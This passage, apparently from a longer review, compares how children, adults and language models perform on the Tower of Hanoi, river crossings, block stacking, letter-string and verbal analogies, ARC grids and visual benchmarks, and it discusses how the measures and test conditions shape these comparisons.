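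Kenneth Kotovsky, John Hayes and Simon (1985) found that people took up to 16 times as long on some versions as on others, even though all the versions had the same number of possible positions. The researchers concluded that people start to make real progress once they can plan two moves at a time, which they can't do while they are struggling to remember and apply the rules. The rule that a large disc may not sit on a small one is easy to remember because it fits everyday experience and the discs are visible. Rules about when a monster may change the size of a globe take more effort to apply. A later experiment, in which people worked on a computer display, found a much smaller difference between easy and hard versions.

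*What's the Problem?* reports a similar effect with two other stories. People solved the ordinary three-disc puzzle, a version about exchanging clothes and a version about a tea ceremony, all with the same solution. They did equally well on the discs and the clothes, but worse on the tea ceremony, which was unfamiliar to them, and worse still when the display left more for them to remember. Practice on the discs or the clothes, but not on the tea ceremony, helped with later versions.

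How hard a puzzle is for people depends on how it is presented. Someone who says that children can solve the Tower of Hanoi normally means a version with solid discs and rules that are easy to see. If a model fails a version with unfamiliar wording, the fair comparison is with people who read the same wording.

### River crossings

Adults find river-crossing puzzles surprisingly hard, given how short the solutions are. The version with three missionaries, three cannibals and a boat for two takes 11 crossings, and there are rarely more than a few legal moves at any point. Much of the difficulty comes at one position, five crossings into the shortest route, when two missionaries and two cannibals are on the far bank with the boat and one of each remains on the near bank.

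Someone has to row back. If one missionary goes, the cannibals outnumber the missionary who stays behind. If one or two cannibals go, they outnumber the missionary on the near bank. Two missionaries could go back, but that would undo the previous crossing. The only other safe move is for one missionary and one cannibal to return together, which leaves two people on the far bank instead of four. A solver who judges progress by how many people have crossed will see this as a step backwards.

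John Thomas (1974), who told the story with hobbits and orcs, found that people had particular difficulty at this point. Robin Jeffries and colleagues (1977) reproduced much of what people do with a program. It preferred crossings that seemed to bring the group closer to the goal and avoided positions it had stored as already visited. People in these experiments also attempted illegal crossings, but they learned of the mistake and could carry on.

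Apple's puzzle about actors and agents has the same rules as the older one about jealous husbands, which are stricter than those of the puzzle about missionaries and cannibals. Stephen Reed, George Ernst and Ranan Banerji (1974) gave people both of the older puzzles. Solving one helped with the other only if the researchers explained how the two were related, and only for people who had started with the husbands. People also often fail, then, to recognise a familiar problem in a new story.

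This evidence doesn't show that people would do as badly as the models on the river crossing with three pairs. A patient adult with a pencil could manage its eleven crossings, and a model that breaks the rules by the fourth is making an early mistake by human standards too. The river crossings are probably a better example for Marcus than the eight-disc tower he chose.

### Block stacking

Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues (2023) measured a human baseline for block stacking in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. They gave 50 people one puzzle each from the set they had used to test models. The puzzles had three to five blocks, and people read the same description of the rules as the models and saw a worked example. Thirty-nine people (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible. GPT-4, the best of the models, solved about a third of the puzzles.

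This result supports Marcus's general point better than his own example does, because people clearly outperformed the models on small puzzles with the same rules. Still, about one adult in five failed a puzzle with five blocks or fewer. Each person tried only one puzzle, so we don't know whether those 11 people lacked the ability or made a slip they would have avoided on a second attempt. The human baseline also doesn't apply to Apple's block puzzles, where the solver had to combine two stacks in alternating order.

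*A comparison of block-stacking heuristics used by preschool children*, a thesis from Virginia Tech, observes that some classic planning programs cannot solve block-stacking problems that are trivial for children. Simple planners fail on a famous puzzle with only three blocks. Block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is a stack with A on B and B on C. A program that completes one part of the goal before turning to the next might first take C off A and put A on B. It then has to take A off again to put B on C. The short solution is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B.

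Those planners were symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules, and researchers later wrote other symbolic programs that handle such cases easily. Failure at a child's puzzle revealed a fault in one method of planning, but it did not show that symbolic programs could never plan. Similarly, a language model's failure on such a puzzle is not enough by itself to support a conclusion about the whole approach.

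### Three different tasks

The popular comparison conflates three tasks. A child playing with a wooden Tower of Hanoi can see where every disc is after each move, rely on perceptual rules, take back a bad move and reach the goal by a roundabout route. An adult may also point out illegal moves. Most of the evidence about children comes from short games of this kind, except for Klahr and Robinson's study, in which children gave their plans in words.

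A student who writes a program to solve the puzzle has to understand its recursive structure but doesn't have to track the discs, because the computer carries out the moves. The same few lines work for three discs or thirty. Marcus thinks any introductory student should manage this, but that is his judgement as a teacher, and he gives no pass rate. Fansher and colleagues note that teachers use the puzzle to explain recursion, but that students often struggle to apply such general strategies to new problems.

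Shojaee and colleagues asked models to list every move in text, so the models had to find a method and carry it out for hundreds of moves, without a display that updated after each move or a warning when a move was illegal. But the models had some advantages over the people in Fansher and colleagues' experiments who tracked the discs mentally. Their earlier moves remained in the text, and they could write down the position of the discs as often as their token budget allowed. The puzzle was probably also in their training data, whereas Fansher and colleagues excluded anyone who knew it, which removed more than a quarter of their online volunteers. Adults who knew a method and had plenty of paper would be a closer match, but there seem to be no figures for such people with eight discs.

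Su and colleagues gave Claude and DeepSeek a task more like the child's, in which a program reported the new position after every move. People do better when they can see the current position, but these two models did worse. The experiment was small, but it is better evidence of a difference between people and models than the eight-disc lists.

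## Experiments that give children and models the same items

Letter-string analogies allow a closer comparison than the Tower of Hanoi, because people and models can get the same problem and give the same kind of answer. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) gave a set of these analogies to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models. The children were just over eight on average, close to the age of the child in Marcus's example. No answer is longer than four characters, so nobody could fail by losing track partway through a long solution, as they could in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 255 moves.

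The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2. All four were released in 2024, and none is a reasoning model. The researchers also tested older and smaller models from the same companies, and these did worse.

### One problem in three alphabets

Everyone attempted five problems in the Latin alphabet, then equivalent problems in the Greek alphabet and in an invented list of symbols. The hardest of the five was to work out what m m n n becomes if c d becomes b d.

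In the example, the first letter moves back one place in the alphabet and the second stays the same. The new string has two pairs of letters, so the solver has to treat each pair as one letter. The m's move back to l's and the n's stay the same, so the answer is l l n n. The table shows the same problem in each alphabet.

| Alphabet | Example | New string | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | c d becomes b d | m m n n | l l n n |
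| Greek | β γ becomes α γ | ν ν ξ ξ | μ μ ξ ξ |
| Symbols | `^ #` becomes `! #` | `= = : :` | `{ { : :` |

Nobody could know the order of the symbols beforehand, so the researchers supplied a list in which `!` comes just before `^`, and `{` just before `=`. The list printed in the study's text has a question mark between `{` and `=`, which would make the answer `? ? : :`. The question mark is probably a misprint, because adults got 89% of the symbol problems right when scored against the answers given here.

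Applying a rule to Greek letters is near transfer because they look somewhat like Latin letters, while applying it to the symbols is far transfer because only the idea of an ordered list carries over.

### Two ways to compare the scores

The table gives the average proportion of correct answers. The last column is the change from the Latin alphabet to the symbols.

| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols | Change |
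|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.89 | +0.01 |
| Children | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.67 | +0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.48 | −0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.27 | −0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.46 | −0.22 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.14 | −0.46 |

GPT-4o and Llama clearly beat the children on the Latin-alphabet items, and GPT-4o did about as well as the adults. Claude and Gemma scored close to the children. Someone who saw only these results might conclude that the best models of 2024 were better at analogies than an eight-year-old.

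Some models did better than the children in the familiar alphabet. But every model did worse in Greek and worse still in symbols, while the children did as well with symbols as with letters.

A solver's score depends on anything that helps or hinders it, including attention, reading, memory and practice. Comparing each solver's scores across alphabets removes the influences that stay the same. For example, a child who often loses concentration will probably lose it in all three alphabets, which lowers every score without creating a difference between them. The change in score between alphabets is therefore better evidence than the score itself of whether a solver has a rule that works on unfamiliar material.

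High starting scores don't explain why the models' scores fell more than the children's, because the models also lost a larger share of their scores. With symbols, the children kept all of their Latin-alphabet score, while GPT-4o kept 56%, Llama 34%, Claude 68% and Gemma 23%.

There were enough children to support the conclusion. If we treat their Latin and symbol scores as independent, the true change could plausibly lie anywhere between a fall of about 0.06 and a gain of about 0.16. Even a fall of 0.06 would be much smaller than Claude's fall of 0.22, which was the smallest among the models.

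Practice may have helped the children, though. The five problems used the same rules in the same order each time, and the symbols came last. Practice could have offset the added difficulty of an unfamiliar alphabet, leaving the average about the same. The models had a similar chance to practice, because each new question came with the whole conversation so far.

### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

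Stevenson and colleagues joined an argument that was already several years old. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave letter strings and other analogies to GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and to students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 did better on average than the 57 students on the letter strings, mainly because of its lead on the simplest problems. The students and the model tended to find the same kinds of problem hard. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without any training on the task.

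Critics suspected that GPT-3 had met similar problems in its training data. One way to check is to change a problem so that memorised material helps less but the reasoning stays the same. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tests models on such altered versions, called counterfactual tasks, including arithmetic in base 9 instead of base 10. A solver with a general procedure should do about as well on both versions, while one that depends on habits tied to the usual version should do worse on the altered one. GPT-4 and the other models did better than chance on most altered tasks, but the researchers concluded that the models relied at least partly on such habits.

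Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, applied this idea to letter strings. They shuffled the alphabet so that it began x y l k w b f z t n j r q a, and made some of the rules skip a letter. In one problem, x y l k becomes x y l k b, which skips w. The solver has to extend t n j r in the same way, to t n j r a, which skips q.

The 121 University of Washington students did about as well as on the original problems. GPT-3 got fewer than one in ten right on four of the six kinds of problem, but did well on the other two, deleting a repeated letter and putting letters in order. Hodel and West point out that these two tasks don't require finding a new letter, because every letter in the answer is already in the question.

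They also objected to using human scores as the standard. Adults would probably outscore children on these problems, but nobody would conclude that children can't reason about something new. Likewise, comparing a model's score with people's can't prove or disprove that the model has this ability. Hodel and West used the students only to check that the altered problems were still reasonable.

Their objection applies to Marcus's argument as much as to the claim that GPT-3 reasons like a student. The children's results with the three alphabets illustrate it. Adults outscored the children by more than 20 percentage points in every alphabet, but each group did as well with the symbols as with the letters, so the children were just as able as the adults to apply what they knew to new material.

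Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested three OpenAI models and 263 people on problems using altered alphabets, with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters moved or with symbols in place of letters. Mitchell also worked on the experiment with children. On the simplest problems, people got about 75% right across all the alphabets, and their accuracy varied little from one to another. GPT-4 got 45% right, and all three models did worse as the alphabet became less familiar, especially with symbols. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, later found a similar decline in a smaller Llama model.

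People are less consistent on harder problems. Lewis and Mitchell complicated some problems, for instance by reversing the new string or doubling each of its letters. With one complication, people got only 36% right, and they did much worse with symbols than with letters. On the hardest problems, people and models both did poorly in every alphabet. The human advantage in transfer is therefore clear for simple rules, the only kind the children had to use, but it may not hold for complicated ones.

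### Could the models count?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that shuffled alphabets test counting as well as analogy, because finding each letter's place in an unfamiliar order involves counting. Counting is a known weakness of language models, so Webb and his colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. It used the programs mostly to look up the positions of letters, although nobody had told it to.

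GPT-4 did about as well as people on the shuffled alphabet when it used programs, and much worse when it didn't. The result was nearly the same with a second shuffled alphabet invented for the experiment, so GPT-4 can't have succeeded just by remembering published problems.

However, the experiment changed two things at once. The version without programs was told to give only the answer, while the other could write as much as it liked and usually worked through the problem in words first, which could account for some of the improvement. In one group of ten problems, GPT-4 had to notice that a sequence skipped a letter. It got nine wrong without using a program to measure the gap, and one right after using one. This suggests that the programs themselves mattered, but ten problems are too few to separate their effect from that of the extra writing.

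Lewis and Mitchell denied that the problems require counting. To find what follows b in a shuffled alphabet, a solver can look at the next letter without knowing that b is the sixth letter. They had also asked the models directly which letter came next or before. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous one in at least 97% of cases, even in shuffled and symbol alphabets. This is a good answer for problems that move one place along the alphabet, but it is less convincing for Hodel and West's version, where the solver must find the letter two places away.

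Both sides agree that GPT-4 did poorly when it had to answer immediately, but they disagree about whether it lacked analogical reasoning or had trouble with one step in the problem. Further tests by Stevenson and colleagues help distinguish between these explanations.

### Knowing the order and using it

In the first test, the models were given an ordered list and had to say which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another. All the models did better with immediate neighbours than with letters two places away. Claude did well in all three alphabets, even though its analogy scores fell from one to the next. GPT-4o did well in Latin and Greek, even though its analogy score fell by 0.22 from Latin to Greek. Llama had trouble with the symbols in both tasks.

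Llama may therefore have failed with symbols because it couldn't find letters in the list. That doesn't explain Claude's failures, because Claude could read the symbols and identify which came before which, but often failed to use that order in an analogy.

The second test reduced the analogies to one rule at a time. For example, if d becomes c, what does h become? All the models could apply every rule in the Latin alphabet. They could also repeat letters or symbols correctly in all three alphabets, which requires no knowledge of their order. But with symbols, they had trouble with the rules that depend on order, even when each was tested alone. Only some models could reliably move forward one place, and they had trouble moving back or moving forward two.

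The children struggled with some of the same rules. Across the three alphabets, they solved 85% of the problems that moved a letter one place forward, but only 52% of those that moved it two. On the hardest problem, the one with m m n n and its equivalents, they got 38% right. GPT-4o (39%) and Llama (44%) did slightly better, while Gemma (25%) and Claude (20%) did worse.

Stevenson and colleagues think that models are worse at moving back through the alphabet than forward because they are trained to predict what comes next. Newer evidence suggests that this difficulty has persisted, at least in small models. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two small models from the Gemma and Qwen families. After seeing two examples, both largely solved problems that required moving the last letter forward, but moving the first letter back was harder. The Gemma model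 got that letter right 23.6% of the time, although it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly.

### Wrong answers and literal ones

A letter-string problem can have more than one reasonable answer. Suppose a b becomes a c c, and the solver has to change g h in the same way. The expected answer is g i i, because the second letter moves forward one place in the alphabet and then doubles. A literal solver might answer g c c, using the rule that the second letter always becomes a pair of c's. Stevenson and colleagues accept that this rule fits the example, but they scored such answers as wrong because people prefer the more general rule.

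No child or adult used the literal rule, but all the models sometimes did. Literal answers made up 13% of GPT-4o's responses, 21% of Gemma's, 8% of Llama's and 5% of Claude's. Counting them as correct would raise GPT-4o's average over the three alphabets from 0.65 to 0.78, compared with 0.66 for the children. Llama would rise to 0.68 and Claude to 0.63.

That change would raise the models' scores more than it would improve their transfer to unfamiliar alphabets. Even if GPT-4o had given all its literal answers in Greek or symbols, they would account for only about two-thirds of its losses in those alphabets. And if the models did shift towards literal answers in unfamiliar alphabets, they would still differ from the children, who kept to the general rule.

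The models' other mistakes were often close to the expected answer. Claude tended to apply only part of the rule, such as moving a letter without doubling it. Six GPT-4o runs gave l m m n on the problem whose answer is m m n n, or on a variant of it, which is two letters off. Children's wrong answers were usually further from the expected one. Three children wrote m m, and about 5% of the children's answers were blank. Stevenson and colleagues suggest that some children had stopped looking for an analogy and were doing something else. A child's low score may therefore partly reflect problems that the child never really attempted.

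### Differences in how people and models took the test

The biggest difference was that children could think before they replied, while the researchers limited each model's response to 10 tokens, enough for the answer but not for any reasoning before it. To solve the problem with m m n n, a model had to work without writing down any steps as it identified the rule, recognised the pairs, found the letter before m and doubled it. The limit may have been especially tight in Greek, because the models had to spell out the letters' names, which can take several tokens each.

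This limit applied in the Latin alphabet too, where GPT-4o still got 85% right, so it can't alone explain the falling scores. But a familiar alphabet needs less working, because a model can rely on having seen l before m many times, whereas in an invented list it must look up the order. Having little room for working could therefore lower scores more with symbols than with letters. The experiment shows that these models transferred the rule poorly when they had to answer immediately, but not that they couldn't transfer it at all.

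The instructions differed in other ways, some of which favoured the models. Each model saw a worked example, in which a changes to b and j changes to k. The children did two practice problems but were not told whether their answers were right. The researchers also tried five ways of wording the questions for the models and used the one that worked best overall. The models still lost accuracy in unfamiliar alphabets, despite both advantages.

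The children saw Greek characters whose order they didn't know, while the models read names such as alpha and beta, which they could already list in order. This difference should have made Greek easier for the models, and it means the near-transfer problems were different tasks for the two groups. The symbols allow a cleaner comparison because neither group had seen them in that order.

Even so, how far the models' scores fell depended partly on the order the researchers chose for the symbols. The original list did not follow the numbering in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. In a smaller repeat, putting the symbols in Unicode order raised Claude's score from 0.40 to 0.72, the same as its Greek score. Gemma's rose from 0.04 to 0.36, Llama's rose only slightly and GPT-4o's did not change. Each figure seems to rest on about 25 answers, so these results are rough.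 Claude's gain still suggests that it was relying on an order it had picked up in training, because the problems had not become easier. It also shows that a single invented list cannot measure far transfer precisely.

Keeping the earlier conversation also had mixed effects. In another small repeat, Claude did better with the conversation in every alphabet, but Llama scored 0.20 on the symbols with it and 0.43 without it. The main experiment may therefore have exaggerated Llama's loss, although 0.43 is still well below its 0.67 in the Latin alphabet.

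All the children came from one public Montessori school in the Netherlands, where this age group doesn't use tablets in class. They took the test on a tablet, with spoken instructions. Children at another school might have scored higher or lower, so 0.62 is not a reliable benchmark for eight-year-olds. The choice of school matters less for the comparison across alphabets, since the same children worked on all three sets. It could still matter if these children were unusually comfortable with unfamiliar problems.

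### What newer models might do

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with reasoning models. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, a review from May 2026, still bases its discussion of letter strings on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models for later work because they wanted to test claims about what models could do with a simple question and no special help. The closest available study, *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero, Wattenhofer and colleagues, 2025), tested o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. It used problems based on Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which the solver completes a grid of patterns, so its results can't replace a repeat with letter strings.

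A reasoning model could write out the symbol list, mark the positions it needs and check its answer. GPT-4 did something similar when it could run programs, so the gap between children and newer models is probably smaller. This is a guess until someone gives the test to both groups. Researchers have also compared children and models on verbal analogies and simple visual puzzles, but those studies are more useful for showing how each group goes wrong.

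Stevenson and colleagues end by asking whether generalising to unfamiliar domains is "what separates human general intelligence from that of artificial general intelligence". Their experiment addresses Marcus's main concern more directly than his Tower of Hanoi example does, because it tests whether a solver can apply a rule to unfamiliar material. If AGI must be as adaptable as human thought, a system that can't apply a simple rule to a new list of symbols falls short of it. Further development of language models might still solve this problem, since larger models in the same study did markedly better on the symbols than smaller ones.

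A repeat would need new symbols. The researchers published their problems and data online, so later models may have met both in training.

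## Comparing patterns of errors

In the letter-string experiment, GPT-4o and the children had almost the same average score, but GPT-4o sometimes followed a literal rule that no child used. Mistakes are often the best evidence that two solvers with the same score used different methods.

Suppose two pupils each get five out of ten subtraction problems right. One always takes the smaller digit from the larger, so that 52 − 38 becomes 26, and fails every problem that requires borrowing. The other knows the method but is careless. If their teacher sets ten more problems, none of which needs borrowing, the first pupil will get them all right and the second will probably get about half. The teacher could predict this difference from the pupils' mistakes, but not from their identical scores.

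Researchers can check whether children and models find the same problems hard, choose the same wrong answers, or make the same kinds of mistake. If models fail the way young children do, they may lack something that young children also lack, but similar mistakes can have different causes.

### Verbal analogies and association

Asked to complete the analogy "horse is to stable as chicken is to what?", a four-year-old may say "egg", because chickens and eggs go together. Older children and adults usually notice that people keep horses in stables, and answer "chicken coop". Psychologists call the four-year-old's method association.

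In *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use it too. They gave eight models 872 Dutch analogies that 14,006 children aged 7 to 12 had solved as a game on an online learning platform. Each problem had five possible answers, all associated with the last word of the question.

All eight models did as well as the children or better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o beat even the 12-year-olds and did about as well as adults. The researchers then left out the first pair of words, so the models saw only the last word. Finally, they checked how each model had done on the full version of the problems it failed without that pair. The table shows the results for four of the models on the 855 problems left after the researchers removed faulty ones.

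| Model | Full analogy | Last word only | Full analogy, where the last word was not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 60% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 58% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 62% | 73% |
| Aya | 67% | 49% | 54% |

When given only the last word, the eight models scored between 28% and 62%, compared with 20% for guessing. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on association, as young children do. But adults scored 57% on the same test, and we wouldn't infer from this that they solve complete analogies by association. A solver may rely on association when it sees only the last word, but use the relation between the first two words when it can see them.

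The table's figures allow a rough estimate of how much association helped. To reach 86% overall, Claude must have solved about 90% of the problems it could also solve from the last word, compared with 80% of the others. For Aya, a weaker model from Cohere, the same calculation gives about 80% and 54%. Association probably helped both models, but Claude seldom needed it. On the problems Claude couldn't solve from the last word, 12-year-olds got 44% right and 7-year-olds only 15%, which is worse than guessing. The tempting wrong answers misled the youngest children far more than they misled Claude. Johnson and colleagues accept that association doesn't fully explain the models' success.

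Children and most of the models did worse when the two halves of an analogy came from distant subjects, and when a wrong answer was more strongly associated with the last word than the right answer was. Claude was the exception, as neither made a clear difference to its performance.

When the models did go wrong, however, they tended to choose different wrong answers from the children. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two solvers for chance:

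κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often two solvers choose the same answer, and p_e is how often they would by chance. If they choose the same wrong answer 55% of the time, and would do so 25% of the time by chance, then κ = 0.30/0.75 = 0.4. κ is 1 when the solvers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

By this measure, the models' errors were much more like one another's than like the children's, especially among models of similar design. GPT-4o and Gemini made errors somewhat like those of adults, although only about four adults answered each problem.

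This is good evidence that the models' errors don't resemble those of children in general, but it is weaker evidence about the youngest children. For each problem, the researchers compared a model's choice with the most common wrong answer among all the children. The platform also matches problems to each child's level, so most of the wrong answers to hard problems probably came from older or abler children. The comparison could therefore have missed a resemblance between models and seven-year-olds.

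### Copying and combining grids

Researchers can learn more from mistakes when solvers construct their own answers instead of choosing from a list. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet, works this way. The solver sees how one or more grids of coloured squares change, then must apply the same rule to another grid.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Solve ARC Visual Analogies Like People Do?*, wrote 16 easier puzzles of this kind, each with one example of the rule. Half used 3 × 3 grids and half used 5 × 5 grids. Visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam solved the puzzles on tablets. The researchers gave language models the same puzzles as rows of numbers, with one number for each colour. The table shows average scores. The models were from 2023 and early 2024, and many were small.

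| Puzzles | Ages 3–5 | Ages 6–8 | Ages 9–11 | Ages 12 and over | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 grids | 17% | 50% | 74% | 80% | 33% |
| 5 × 5 grids | no data | 56% | 74% | 65% | 12% |

Two raters sorted the wrong answers without knowing whether each came from a person or a model. They found these kinds of mistake:

- **Copying:** the solver reproduces one of the grids in the question, with few or no changes.
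- **Combining:** the solver merges the grids, for example by including every coloured square from all of them.
- **Partly applying the rule:** the solver seems to understand the idea but gets a detail wrong, such as the colour of a square.
- **Other mistakes:** the answer has no clear connection with the puzzle.

Copying was the most common mistake among children up to age eight but rare among older children. Models often copied too, which Opiełka and colleagues describe as a fallback strategy that models share with young children. On the larger grids, models combined grids more often than people did. Some did arithmetic with the colour codes, subtracting teal (4) from purple (6) to get orange (2). Models rarely made the mistake most typical of older children, which was applying the right idea with a wrong detail.

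Copying and combining were most common among the weakest models, while OpenAI's GPT models rarely copied. The resemblance to young children therefore applies mainly to weak models of that period.

Copying may also have different causes in children and language models. A young child may copy a grid because it is the most noticeable thing on the screen. A language model has learned to continue text, and text often repeats itself, so repeating a block of numbers may be a likely continuation whatever the puzzle is.

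The number format may have encouraged the arithmetic. Opiełka and colleagues doubt that it explains all the combining, because GPT-4 Vision did this often even though it could see the pictures. But they gave that model the numbers as well, so the format may have influenced its mistakes too.

Two of the puzzles could each be solved either by using the idea of being inside or outside a shape or by removing certain rows or columns. Among people who solved them, 82% used the idea of inside and outside. Only one of the seven correct model answers did. Seven answers are too few for a firm conclusion, but puzzles like these could reveal differences in method even when every answer is correct.

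### Six tasks and three levels of comparison

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared children with vision-language models, which are language models that can also process images, on a wider range of abilities. It used data from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12, of whom 1,020 lived in Colombia, 339 in Germany and 188 in Canada. The models ranged from small open ones that anyone can download to the commercial models GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

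| Task | What the solver has to do | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Match a word to one of four pictures | Well |
| Sentence understanding | Match a sentence to one of four pictures | Well |
| Mathematics | Answer questions on topics from naming numbers to fractions | Well |
| Theory of mind | Say what characters in a story believe or feel | Better with size |
| Matrix reasoning | Complete a pattern of pictures in a 3 × 3 grid | Poorly, even the best models |
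| Mental rotation | Tell a rotated shape from its mirror image | About as well as guessing |

GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every mathematics item in the comparison right, but no model could reliably tell a rotated shape from a reflected one.

The researchers limited the open models to 1,024 tokens of output and the commercial ones to 2,048. A model that needs many steps to solve a matrix problem might reach the limit before it finishes, so some of the low scores may understate what the models can do. In preliminary tests, very small models often used all their tokens on step-by-step reasoning and never gave a usable answer. Performance on mental rotation seems harder to improve, because none of the instructions the researchers tried on a selection of open models reliably raised scores above chance.

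The children didn't all answer the same items. The software chose easier or harder ones to suit each child, so a seven-year-old and a twelve-year-old could both get 70% right on very different tests. To put them on one scale, Tan and colleagues used the Rasch model, which gives each child an ability θ and each item a difficulty δ. The probability of a correct answer is then

P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ)).

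A child whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. If the child's ability is one unit higher, the chance is e/(1 + e), or about 73%. The researchers also allowed for guessing. On an item with four answers, a 25% chance of guessing correctly raises that 73% to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.73, or about 80%. With these estimates of ability and difficulty, they could predict how each child would have done on items the child never saw.

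They then compared children and models at three levels, starting with whole tasks. The tasks that were hard for children also tended to be hard for larger and more accurate models. But the commercial models matched the children's pattern less closely than two random halves of the children matched each other, which is a useful benchmark for how much agreement to expect. With only six tasks, though, one or two can strongly affect the result, and the researchers attribute the gap to the models' high vocabulary scores and very low scores on mental rotation.

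Within each task, the researchers checked whether the items that children found easy were also easy for models. The correlations were mostly positive but small. In mathematics, children struggled most with multiplication and fractions, while models struggled most with counting objects in a picture. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, but models did slightly better with solid ones. At the third level, the researchers compared the particular answers that children and models chose.

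### A measure that penalises consistency

To compare answers, Tan and colleagues ran each model at least ten times on every item, shuffling the options, and recorded how often it chose each one. They compared these proportions with those of children in the same band of ability, using a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ d ln(d/m)

For each possible answer, d is the proportion of children who chose it and m is the proportion of runs in which the model did. The sum covers all the answers. If the proportions match exactly, D is zero. D would be infinite if the model never gave an answer that some children chose, so the researchers added 10⁻¹² to each proportion.

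Suppose 60% of children choose answer A, 30% choose B, 10% choose C and nobody chooses D. For a model that chooses these answers 90%, 5%, 5% and 0% of the time, the divergence is

0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) ≈ −0.24 + 0.54 + 0.07 ≈ 0.36.

For a model that always chooses A, it is

0.6 ln(0.6/1) + 0.3 ln(0.3/10⁻¹²) + 0.1 ln(0.1/10⁻¹²) ≈ −0.31 + 7.93 + 2.53 ≈ 10.2.

The table adds two more models for comparison.

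| How often the model chooses A, B, C and D | Divergence from the children |
|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10%, 0% | 0 |
| 90%, 5%, 5%, 0% | 0.36 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.49 |
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 10.2 |
| 0%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 18.4 |

A model that guesses at random scores 0.49, so by this measure it is far more like the children than a model that always gives their favourite answer. The measure therefore heavily penalises very consistent models, even when their answers are right. The penalty's size depends mostly on the tiny number the researchers added. If they had added 0.001 instead, the model that always chooses A would have scored about 1.9.

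Ten runs is also a small sample for this measure. Even a model with exactly the children's probability of choosing each answer, including 10% for C, would never choose C in about 35% of ten-run samples (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). In those samples, the missing answer would add about 2.5 to the divergence.

Tan and colleagues found that in mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, larger models answered more like abler children, while the smallest models' answers were closer to those of less able children, who were often younger. They take this as a sign that small models can match these children's errors, though guessing could also produce much the same result. When children or models don't know an answer, they spread their choices over the options. A strong model and an able child will agree because both are usually right.

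The problem is clearest in mental rotation, where the models did no better than chance, yet their divergence from the children was fairly low. If 70% of children choose the correct shape from two, a model that guesses at random has a divergence of only 0.08. To compare only the mistakes, researchers would have to exclude the correct answers, as Johnson and colleagues did.

### Visual tasks for younger children

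Two other studies tested children on visual tasks. *KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) gave ten puzzles about everyday objects to each of 42 children aged three to five. In one kind of puzzle, a toy appears and then a second one joins it. The solver has to say what kind of change this is (number), describe it exactly (one more) and then choose the picture that shows the same change to a different object.

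This shows where a solver goes wrong. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4 Vision were better than the children at recognising that an object had changed colour or rotated. But the models did worse at each later step, and at the last one o1 did worse than the children on changes in number and on reflections. Even when told the correct rule, the models still had trouble applying it to number, rotation and reflection. The children could usually carry out all three steps.

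In the last step, o1 tended to make the most errors on the kinds of change that children also got wrong and that adults took longest over. Yiu and colleagues caution that this does not mean o1 and children work in the same way. Some changes may be harder for any solver.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models from late 2025 on 388 visual questions, such as following a line through a tangle or counting blocks in a pile. Adults got 94.1% right. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model, got 49.7%, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 14.2%. The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. On those 20 questions, most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds.

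On a test with 20 questions, a difference of 20 percentage points is only four questions. The children all came from one school, so these ages are approximate. The gap between models and adults on the full set is much better established.

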